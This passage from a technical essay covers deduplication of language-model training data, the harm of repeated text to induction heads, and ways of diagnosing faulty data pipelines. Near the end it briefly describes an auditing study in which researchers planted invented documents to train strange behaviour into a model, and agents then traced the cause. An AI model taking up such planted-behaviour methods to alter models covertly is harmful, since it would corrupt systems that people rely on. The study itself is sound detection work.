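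By then the practice was widespread. In January 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) described removing near copies from the training text of a model with 530 billion parameters. In April, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), on a model from the research group EleutherAI, reported that every larger model whose data had been described in enough detail had used deduplication, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. GPT-3 is a doubtful exception, because *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists it as having lost about 10% of its data to the removal of near copies.

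Anthropic was also deduplicating its training data before the study. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021) describes the company's training text as "globally fuzzily deduplicated" and shown to the model only once. It credits Danny Hernandez, later the lead author of the repetition study, with leading research on data quality. The corpus contained 220 billion tokens of filtered web text and 128 billion of books, the same figures given for the 2022 experiments. Hernandez and colleagues therefore almost certainly began with deduplicated text and put copies back into it. They offer their results to dataset builders as "some insights and potential diagnostics", but they describe no change to Anthropic's pipeline.

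### What each method catches

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a document into a short number, and identical documents always give the same number, so a program can find every exact copy in one pass by recording the numbers it has seen. This method misses near copies, because changing a single character changes the number. Hashing each paragraph separately also catches paragraphs copied into otherwise different pages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the builders of Dolma, an open corpus, hashed both whole documents and paragraphs. They stored the hashes in Bloom filters, compact records that never miss a repeat but occasionally flag new text as one.

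A suffix array finds copied passages wherever they begin. The program joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. For the word "banana", the sorted list is

a · ana · anana · banana · na · nana

and the two occurrences of "ana" are now next to each other. In a sorted corpus, comparing each entry with its neighbour finds all repeated passages. Lee and colleagues removed matches of at least 50 tokens. This catches a licence header or a long quotation inside different documents, but it misses a template in which a name or date changes every 40 tokens. It also takes a lot of storage, about 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens.

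Templates are where MinHash works best. It represents each document as the set of all its $n$-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two such sets:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If a program hashes every $n$-gram in both documents and keeps only the smallest number from each, the two smallest numbers match with probability $J$. Lee and colleagues repeated this with 9,000 hash functions, arranged in 450 groups of 20. They treated two documents as possible copies if all 20 numbers in any group matched, which happens with probability

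$$P = 1-(1-J^{20})^{450}.$$

The method's chance of detecting a pair of similar documents is over 99% at a similarity of 0.8, 76% at 0.75 and 30% at 0.7, but only 0.04% at 0.5, so it has a fairly sharp cut-off. It detects travel advertisements that are identical except for the cities and dates.

The longer the runs of words being compared, the fewer edits the method tolerates. On a 1,000-word page, each changed word alters up to five runs if the runs are five words long, and up to 13 if they are 13 words long. About 22 widely spaced changes reduce the similarity to 0.8 with five-word runs, but eight or nine are enough with 13-word runs. Two corpora described as deduplicated can therefore differ considerably in the near copies they contain. The Gopher researchers used 13-grams and a threshold of 0.8, as did the builders of SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus described in *SlimPajama-DC*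 (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023).

None of these methods recognises a paraphrase. To find paraphrases, a developer can compare embeddings, the vectors that a trained model uses to represent a text's meaning. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes one such method, SemDeDup, which groups documents into clusters to reduce the number of comparisons, then removes those whose vectors are very close together. SemDeDup could also remove independent reports of the same event.

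Some pipelines combine several methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes exact hashing of whole documents, then MinHash, then a suffix-array method that tolerates small differences. Penedo and colleagues tested combinations on models with about a billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. Average accuracy on three tasks was 43.5% without deduplication, 46.6% with MinHash alone, 47.2% with only exactly repeated passages removed, and 47.1% with both methods. In this small test, MinHash alone brought most of the benefit, and adding it to the removal of exact passages did not improve accuracy.

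Deduplication always misses some copies. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, even models trained on deduplicated data completed a prompt with its original continuation more often when the prompt came from text that had been duplicated. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests this is because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to be imperfect, and because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

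### How later papers used the 2022 study

The 2022 study most clearly influenced RefinedWeb, a corpus of five trillion tokens of web text. Penedo and colleagues say that Lee and colleagues inspired their strict deduplication. They cite Hernandez and colleagues for two further reasons to deduplicate: duplicates favour memorization over generalization, and the harm grows with model size. They write that a hundred duplicates harm a model with a billion parameters, and that even a few could have a disproportionate effect at 175 billion.

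The study by Hernandez and colleagues also affected how Penedo and colleagues obtained more training text. They collected more instead of training on the same text several times because they were uncertain whether large models could tolerate several epochs, and they cited the study for that uncertainty. This decision was about repeating a whole corpus rather than removing accidental copies. It also relied on the study's extrapolation to very large models, which is one of its least secure results. None of these passages mentions induction heads.

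Shen and colleagues justify deduplication in more general terms. They write that redundant text slows training, may cause overfitting and makes poor use of a model's capacity, and they cite RefinedWeb as evidence of greater efficiency and less memorization. Their point about capacity resembles Hernandez and colleagues' proposed explanation, but Shen and colleagues do not say which abilities a model might lose. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) directly cites the 2022 study for the claim that duplicates can make training unstable and lead to overfitting and poor generalization.

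Research on repetition itself has discussed the finding on induction heads more. Chudnovsky and colleagues mention the finding when they describe earlier work, but their own argument is about wasted computation.

A corpus builder deciding whether to deduplicate would understandably cite the loss results and leave out induction heads, because the loss results directly show how much repeated data harms the model. The damage to induction heads is a further but less certain reason to deduplicate. It would matter more if it led developers to remove different text.

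### When removing more copies does not help

Deduplication usually improves models, but the benefit varies widely. Penedo and colleagues applied their own deduplication to four existing datasets and trained models with about a billion parameters on each version. The table shows average accuracy across six tasks.

| Dataset | Text removed | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
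| OSCAR-21.09 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR-22.01 | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |

Deduplication helped more on datasets with more duplicates. A 0.2-point difference could easily be noise, but the improvement on OSCAR-22.01, which its publishers had not deduplicated, is less likely to be.

The Pythia results were less encouraging. The models' developers found almost no difference in performance between the original and deduplicated versions. On a different set of tasks, Penedo and colleagues found that the deduplicated models did slightly better. They suggest several reasons for the small benefit. The most frequently copied text on the web is often spam, while copies in a curated collection like the Pile may be less harmful. Pythia's deduplication also removed only about 30% of the text, while their own removed 45%, and the deduplicated Pythia models trained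 on part of their text twice.

The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B trained it on the Pile without deduplicating the data and saw no sign of harm. The model's validation loss kept falling after the first pass through the data. But they had no matching model trained on deduplicated text, so their result doesn't show how the duplicates affected the model. They were reluctant to rule out harm because so many other researchers had found it.

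FineWeb, a later web corpus, is the best-known case in which removing more copies gave a worse result. It draws on 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that crawls the web repeatedly. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing near copies across all the snapshots barely improved on no deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked much better, even though the same page could then survive in many of them. In the oldest snapshot, removal across all snapshots had deleted more than 90% of the text, and a model trained on what remained did worse than one trained on a deduplicated version of the deleted text. Good pages tend to stay online and get copied, while many pages of advertising or random keywords exist only once.

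The FineWeb comparison provides little evidence about the repeat counts that Hernandez and colleagues found most harmful. The test models were trained on 350 billion tokens sampled from about 20 trillion. A page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would appear fewer than two times on average in such a sample, compared with 96 times in the full corpus.

Some developers put copies back after removing them. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, describes this approach in TxT360, another web corpus. TxT360's builders removed near copies across 99 snapshots, which cut the text by 80% and left 4.83 trillion tokens. To recover some of the valuable content, they proposed "rehydration", which repeats a document more often if it originally had more copies. This treats the number of copies as a sign of quality, but popular documents may then be repeated often enough to harm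 the model.

Developers also repeat sources they consider good. The Gopher researchers exempted Wikipedia and GitHub from deduplication. Shen and colleagues removed copies both within and between sources, which cut their corpus roughly in half, and then trained on some sources more than once. In one of their mixtures, Wikipedia supplied 24.2% of 330 billion training tokens, or about 80 billion. SlimPajama contains only about 24 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so training must have included more than three passes through it. This mixture did worse than most of the others on four standard benchmarks. The heavy reliance on one kind of text is a simpler explanation than repetition, which is an unlikely cause because harm to a model with 1.3 billion parameters starts at about 33 passes.

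Hernandez and colleagues repeated only randomly chosen documents, but they think it "plausible that the results would carry over" to good sources repeated on purpose.

It is also unclear whether removing copies makes it safer to train on a corpus several times. Penedo and colleagues trained models on 30 billion tokens in total, over 1 to 100 epochs, and found that repeated passes did less harm when the text was deduplicated, but the results varied widely between tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens of C4, with and without further deduplication. The best number of epochs was 59 in both cases. Test loss was higher after deduplication, but they measured it on ordinary C4, where some test passages have copies in the training set, which favors a model that has memorized them.

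### What the mechanism would recommend

If a developer accepted the whole account of Hernandez and colleagues and wanted to protect a model's ability to copy, the sensible policy would be to remove the copies most likely to damage induction heads and keep the text that helps form them, rather than remove all duplicates.

Damage peaks at intermediate repeat counts, so the developer would not simply start with the most frequent text. In C4, Lee and colleagues found about 1.8 million groups of near copies with only two members and 280 groups with more than 5,000, the largest of which had 250,933. For a model with 800 million parameters, the harmful band runs from about 43 to 1,800 repeats, so groups of a few dozen to several hundred copies would matter most, provided that together they made up a noticeable share of the training text. The sentence about weddings, with 61,036 copies, is well above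 that band, and its copies total under 5 million tokens, or about 0.003% of C4.

Deleting only the passages whose number of copies falls in the range that harms test loss would be a poor rule. Once a program has found a group of copies, deleting them takes little extra work, and keeping 5,000 copies of a page wastes training compute even if it does no further harm. Protecting privacy also requires a stricter limit on copies than protecting test loss does. Ten copies of a passage are below the harmful range for an 800-million-parameter model, but they make the passage about 1,000 times as likely to reappear in a model's output as a single copy would.

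Repeat counts are more useful when a developer has a reason to keep several copies, as in rehydration, but the limit depends on the model. The formula from Hernandez and colleagues puts the start of the harmful band at about 13 repeats for a model with 7 billion parameters and 3 or 4 for one with 70 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that the publisher of a corpus for models of every size cannot choose one safe number. It would be better to publish the number of copies alongside each document and let developers decide. The advice on intermediate counts follows from the loss curves alone and does not depend on the evidence about induction heads.

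The advice to keep text with internal repetition depends on evidence about induction heads. The Gopher researchers removed web pages in which more than 30% of the lines or paragraphs were duplicates, or in which the most common pair of words made up more than 20% of the characters. They set lower limits for longer phrases, down to 10% for repeated runs of ten words. They noticed that very repetitive pages tend to be uninformative, and suspected that such pages teach models to repeat themselves. Penedo and colleagues adopted the same rules for RefinedWeb.

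These rules can remove the kind of text that Chen and colleagues found most useful for forming induction heads. For example, a page might have 100 records, each with one line of data between an opening and a closing tag. If the tags are the same in every record, about two thirds of the lines are duplicates, which is more than twice the limit. If the page appears only once on the web, removing it does not reduce repetition across training.

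Deduplication can also remove long passages that a model could have learned to copy from its context. A suffix array of the whole corpus finds a passage repeated within one document as easily as one shared by two documents, so these passages are lost if the program deletes both kinds of match. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their method in terms of passages shared by different examples.

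Removing repetitive pages probably does little harm in practice. The Gopher researchers applied the repetition filter only to their web pages, so the model still saw repetitive code from GitHub. RefinedWeb excludes GitHub altogether, but ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases. Chen and colleagues found that no particular samples were essential, so strict filtering would be more likely to delay induction heads than to prevent them. Training two models, one with the filter and one without, and comparing their prefix-matching scores would settle the question with fairly little compute.

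Another option is to leave duplicated passages in the text but exclude them from the loss. The model could still use them as context, but would not be directly trained to memorize them. In a small comparison by Penedo and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%, while cutting the passages out raised it to 47.2%. Some disadvantage is expected because the excluded tokens still use up part of the training run.

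The model trained with some tokens excluded did better than the one trained on everything. The excluded tokens probably counted towards the 30 billion, in which case this model learned from fewer tokens, and training on the copies was worse than learning nothing from them. That would agree with the main finding of Hernandez and colleagues, but the evidence is one small comparison of benchmark scores, with no measurement of copying.

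Most of these pipelines treat a group of two copies the same way as a group of 200,000. RefinedWeb keeps one random document from each group of near copies, and *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled one. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) notes that some methods give duplicates less weight instead of deleting them, which could in principle keep each document below a chosen repeat count. TxT360 uses the number of copies to show popular documents more often. None of these pipelines adjusts its limits to model size or uses prefix-matching scores to check whether its handling of duplicates helps or harms copying.

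## What internal measurements can reveal about a faulty data pipeline

Hernandez and colleagues present their results as "a tool for predicting and diagnosing" problems caused by repeated data. Diagnosing a bad training run involves four tasks, and a measurement that helps with one may be useless for another:

- Detection means noticing that something is wrong with the run.
- Identification means working out what kind of fault it is, such as duplicated documents, a missing source or an unsuitable batch size.
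- Location means finding the documents responsible, or the step in the pipeline that mishandled them.
- Repair means deciding what to do about the data, and about the model that has already trained on it.

The 2022 experiments did not directly test any of these tasks, because the researchers always knew which models had seen repeated text, while an engineer with a disappointing model would not.

### One document in a thousand, shown 100 times

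Suppose a bug in the data pipeline repeats 0.1% of the documents 100 times while a model with 800 million parameters trains on 100 billion tokens. The repeated documents contain 100 million tokens and, with repetition, make up a tenth of the training text. This is the best-known case from 2022, and the table compares it with a healthy run. Losses are in nats per token. The last two rows are less certain because they rest on the finding that copying and prefix matching worsened more than test loss at this repeated fraction.

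| Measurement | Healthy run | Faulty run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Showings of each document in the pool | 1 | 100 |
| Average training loss | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Training loss on the repeated documents | about 2.0 | near 0 |
| Test loss | about 2.0 | almost 2.2 |
| Effective size, judged by copying | 800 million | probably under 400 million |
| Effective size, judged by prefix matching | 800 million | probably under 400 million |

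Counting duplicates is the cheapest of these checks and gives the clearest answer. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the model reads 100 million of them, including copies, and the pool holds 100,000 distinct documents. An engineer who hashed just 10,000 documents, picked at random from the whole run, would expect to find about five identical pairs:

$$100{,}000\times\binom{100}{2}\times\left(\frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\approx 5.$$

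A clean run would contain almost no repeats. The count has to cover the text that the model actually received, because a bug in the loading program can repeat text even when the corpus on disk is perfectly deduplicated. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a thorough check of this kind. Researchers planted copies of chosen documents in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Before training, they compared the hashes of all 64 data files with those recorded when the files were written. Afterwards, they used the trainer's record of the data order to confirm that all 12,414 planted copies had been in the intended positions.

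The warning sign that Hernandez and colleagues suggest, a low training loss on the repeated documents, requires no analysis of attention heads. However, an engineer who is unaware of the bug won't know which documents to check, and the average loss over all training text doesn't reveal the problem. Once the model has memorized the copies, that average is about 1.98, which looks slightly better than in a healthy run. The engineer would have to record the loss for every document and inspect those with losses near zero. If the run was meant to show each document only once, a large group of such documents is a strong hint of unintended repetition.

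The gap between training loss and test loss is easier to check. The two should be almost equal when all the text is new, but here training loss would be 1.98 and test loss 2.2. Repetition doesn't always produce a gap, though. Chai and Xiong found almost none when they showed the model copies in a row.

Copies that arrive together can instead cause dips in the training loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained in several phases, describes 16 small dips during each phase. The pipeline had cut long documents into pieces of 8,192 tokens and sorted them by hash, which placed identical pieces side by side. The developers traced the dips to these duplicates and found no measurable effect on training. Copies scattered at random, as in the example, would produce no dips but could do far more harm.

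Test loss reveals little without something to compare it with. If a faulty pipeline raises a model's loss to 2.2, that loss may be normal for a healthy model half the size. Comparing it with an older model's loss doesn't help if the training text has changed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on OLMo 2, notes that the new model's training loss was higher than its predecessor's because the training text had changed.

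A clean run of the same size would show whether the repeated data had raised the loss, but it would double the computation. Clean runs with 25, 50 and 100 million parameters on the same amount of text would take about 22% of the original computation, and a scaling law fitted to them should predict a loss of about 2.0 for the full-sized model. Small runs fed by the same faulty program might work almost as well as clean ones, because with 122 repeats, the models in the 2022 experiments stayed close to the scaling law for clean data up to about 100 million parameters. For the same reason, a small trial run would not reveal the bug.

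### Detecting a problem that test loss misses

The case for measuring more than test loss is strongest for mild faults. When 3% of the training text was repeated, test loss rose by at most about 2%, or 0.04 nats, which an engineer could easily mistake for an error in the extrapolated scaling law. Copying and prefix matching degraded more at that repeated fraction. Even allowing for the fact that effective size can exaggerate small changes, measuring them could reveal a fault that test loss would miss.

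The copying test is the more sensitive of the two, and it doesn't require examining the model's internals. The engineer runs the model on a repeated passage and records its loss on each copy. A healthy model's loss should fall as the copies accumulate, so even without a reference run, a flat curve shows that something has gone badly wrong. A moderate weakness would be hard to recognise without clean models for comparison.

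Prefix matching has an advantage over test loss: it is measured on random tokens, so it depends much less on the language or subject of the training text. An engineer could therefore use it to compare the heads of two models trained on different text, where comparing losses would mean little. *What Survives the Reset* applies prefix matching even to models whose token vectors researchers had replaced with new ones. However, a model's accuracy in continuing the same random tokens has the same advantage.

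Induction heads might also give an earlier warning of damage than accuracy does. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that, in one model tracked through training, prefix matching rose slightly before accuracy on repeated random sequences. Accuracy improves only when the right token becomes the model's top choice, whereas a head can begin to attend to the right place sooner. Damage might appear in the same order, but no study seems to have checked. Even if it does, the engineer might not need the attention weights, because the average rank of the right token changed at about the same time as the prefix-matching score, and the engineer can calculate that rank from the model's output.

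Turning the scores into an alarm requires a cut-off, and there is no standard one. *What Survives the Reset* counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, where chance is about 0.008. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more flexible rule:

$$K=\max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\,K_{0.1}),\,K_{0.3}\big).$$

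Here $K$ is the number of heads to count, $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers that score above 0.1 and 0.3, and $K_{\text{elbow}}$ is the position of the bend in the curve of ranked scores. The flexible rule can hide damage that a fixed cut-off would reveal. Suppose ten heads score 0.8 in a healthy model and 0.2 in the faulty one, while all the others stay near zero. With a fixed cut-off of 0.3, the count falls from ten to none. The flexible rule could still give ten for both models, because the bend in the curve is in the same place.

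The simpler checks can also reveal the fault earlier. A duplicate count can show it before training starts, or within the first few percent of the run if the bug is in the loading program. Training loss on the copies falls as the model memorizes them. Measurements of copying and prefix matching can reveal the damage only after it has occurred.

### Identifying duplication as the cause

A low prefix-matching score has many possible causes. Short contexts and training text with too little internal repetition both weaken induction heads or prevent them from forming. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* reports that no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Changing the loss can have a similar effect, as HAPAX showed.

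Larger batches left weaker induction heads after a billion tokens of training, possibly in part because they allow fewer updates. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, a billion tokens allow only about 1,900 updates, and by the researchers' formula the heads start to form after about 775 of them. With 16 sequences in each batch, the heads start to form after about 2,800 of 61,000 updates. An engineer who compared two such models after the same number of tokens might see a difference caused by batch size rather than by the data.

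A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose harmful duplication affects 5% of a developer's runs, and some other cause of weak induction heads affects 20%. The table gives the chance of a low score in each case.

| State of the run | Share of runs | Chance of a low score | Share of runs with this state and a low score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful duplication | 5% | 80% | 4.00% |
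| Another cause of weak heads | 20% | 50% | 10.00% |
| Nothing wrong | 75% | 5% | 3.75% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of duplication after a low score is

$$P(\text{duplication}\mid\text{low score})=\frac{4.00}{4.00+10.00+3.75}\approx 0.23.$$

Under these assumptions, a low score is about 5.5 times as common with duplication as without it, so a low score raises the probability of duplication from 5% to about 22%. Another cause is still more likely. To raise the probability to 90%, a low score would have to be 171 times as common with duplication as without it.

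The prefix-matching score is more useful in combination with other evidence. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a large group of supposedly new documents has a training loss near zero in 95% of runs with harmful duplication and in 5% of other runs. That sign alone would raise the probability of duplication to 50%, and adding a low prefix-matching score would raise it to about 85%, provided that the two signs are independent given whether the run has harmful duplication. But the engineer could also hash the documents with near-zero loss, and finding 100 copies of each would prove the duplication directly.

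A duplicate count cannot show that the copies did harm. In the Mellum 2 case, they apparently did none. In the worked example, 100 repeats is within the harmful band, so it would be reasonable to predict harm, and test loss and a copying test would show whether it had occurred.

Hernandez and colleagues don't report error rates for prefix matching as a test for duplication, and no other study appears to have published them. Estimating a false-alarm rate would take many healthy runs with different batch sizes, contexts and sources. If 20 such runs produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

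Internal evidence would be more valuable if the duplicates were hard to count. Suppose the bug sent the same documents through a translation or paraphrasing program 100 times. Exact hashes would not match, and the training loss might not approach zero because the wording would keep changing. Prefix matching would help only if semantic copies damage induction heads, which nobody has shown. The gradient comparisons of Kazdan and colleagues are more promising because they directly test whether a model learns much the same thing from two documents.

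### Locating the documents responsible

A prefix-matching score contains no information about particular documents, so locating the faulty data requires another method. The influence functions of Chen and colleagues are the most direct attempt to connect a head with the training text that affects it. In principle, a large negative influence estimate would point to text that weakens the head.

The published tests are more limited. Chen and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining only with the samples that helped a head most, and only in models with up to 160 million parameters. For two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they inspected the top samples but lacked the resources to retrain. They also found it infeasible to score a whole corpus, so they analysed only the period when the heads formed. If repeated text damages heads later in training, that analysis would miss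 it.

The choice of period also matters because a training example's influence can change as the model learns. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues trained a small network to learn the properties of plants and animals. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" during the earlier stage and hurt it during the later one. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the reversal. Removing an example changed the loss most when it was done at the time of the example's greatest estimated influence. An engineer who analysed only the finished model could therefore blame the wrong documents.

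Influence functions are also difficult to use on exact copies. An influence function estimates the effect of giving one sample slightly more weight, but a single copy out of 100 may have very little effect, because the harm comes from all of them together. To add up their influence, the engineer would first have to find and group the duplicates.

### How Ai2 found repeated sequences in its training data

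Ai2's developers diagnosed a data problem with the help of the gradient norm, an internal measurement that can be used without knowing what any head or neuron does. During the training of OLMo-0424, the predecessor of OLMo 2, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly. The gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the loss on a batch is to small changes in the weights, jumped more often, and frequently before the loss did. The developers looked at the batches where this happened and found many long runs of repeated n-grams.

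A loss spike occurs at a particular step, and the step number identifies the batch. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool, built partly for this purpose, that extracts the training text used at any given step. This method would not work for the 100 scattered copies in the example, because their harm builds up over the whole run. Hernandez and colleagues wondered whether some loss spikes might be very brief cases of double descent, in which a model memorizes an easy batch in a single update, but they did not test the idea.

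The link between sequences and spikes was only statistical. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not a small one, or with one ordering of the data but not another. The developers also found the same sequences in batches without spikes. This evidence was too weak to blame any single document, so they tested long repetitive sequences as a group. They compared a run that trained on these sequences with one that ignored them, and many of the gradient spikes disappeared in the second run. Some remained, and the slow growth of the gradient norm over the run did not change.

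This repetition was within a context, not across training. The OLMo 2 filter removes any document that contains the same sequence of up to 13 tokens 32 or more times in a row. It would keep all 100 copies of an ordinary news article. Exact deduplication would remove the extra copies but keep a unique page that consists of one word repeated a thousand times.

### How Anthropic traced unexpected replies in Russian

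Internal analysis played a larger part in a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic's safety report for the model. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply was a late-night message that mentioned vodka. The model's internal vectors already represented Russian several words before "vodka", so that word does not fully explain the reply. In five conversations, each with a different language, the researchers found that the model represented the language long before it began to use it.

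The system card does not name a cause, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does. The researchers train one language model to describe an internal vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more of the vector's information the description must contain. For the prompt about vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the writer as a Russian speaker using English. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

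The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some fine-tuning examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the research, calls these examples the cause, but in the paper the researchers claim only to have corroborated their hypothesis. Neither gives the number of faulty examples or reports retraining a model without them, so the explanation is very plausible but not proved.

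This fault was noticed without internal analysis, because anyone could see that the replies were in the wrong language. The analysis helped identify the fault, and that helped locate it. The descriptions included the idea that the user was "really" a speaker of another language, which suggested what to search for. A low prefix-matching score gives no such lead. However, a program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its response could have found the faulty examples without access to the model, though the difficulty was in thinking of that check.

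In an experiment from the same paper, internal evidence helped AI agents most when they had no data to search or were likely to search the wrong part of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the agents to find the root cause of strange behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The cause was a set of invented documents in the model's pre-training text. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes found the cause without access to the training data. When agents could search only the pre-training text, they did well without the descriptions, and adding them brought no benefit. When agents could search all the data, they mostly looked in the fine-tuning examples, and the descriptions improved their success rate.

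The descriptions often include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them in other ways. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, which makes the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of text. Engineers could use it to follow up a suspicion about a few prompts, but not to screen a training corpus.

### Choosing a repair

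In the worked example, the data is simple to repair. The engineer fixes the bug, keeps one copy of each document and replaces the other 9.9 billion tokens with new text. These steps are the same whether or not the copies damaged induction heads. Identifying the cause of weak heads matters much more, because deduplication would not help a model whose heads were weakened by a large batch size.

Deciding what to do with the model is harder. If the engineer finds the bug a tenth of the way through training, each document in the pool has appeared about ten times. That is well below the 43 repeats at which the harmful band starts for this model, so continuing on clean text is probably safe. If the run has finished, the engineer can either start again or train the model further on clean text.

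The closest evidence on whether the damage can be repaired comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on Python removed most of it. It is unclear how fully the model recovered. The paper's main text treats the damaged model as worse than one trained on unique text even after fine-tuning, while a figure caption describes it as far behind for several billion tokens and then catching up. Nobody appears to have tested the more natural repair of continuing training on new text of the original kind.

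Copying and prefix-matching tests would be useful during such a repair. The engineer would already know the fault and could compare the model's scores with its earlier ones, so the many other causes of a low score would matter less. If test loss improved but copying did not, training on more text with internal repetition might help.

Repairs can have side effects, so they need checking too. Ai2 added a safeguard to its training program that excludes repetitive sequences from the loss. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that the safeguard excluded 43 pieces of text from 18 of the planted documents. Two of these documents had only one copy and consisted of a single piece, so the model learned nothing from them. The safeguard would also exclude text like the repeated "Aczg" that Chen and colleagues found among the samples most helpful to induction heads. Any one sample mattered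 little in their experiments, so the effect on copying is probably small, but the OLMo 2 report does not measure this effect.
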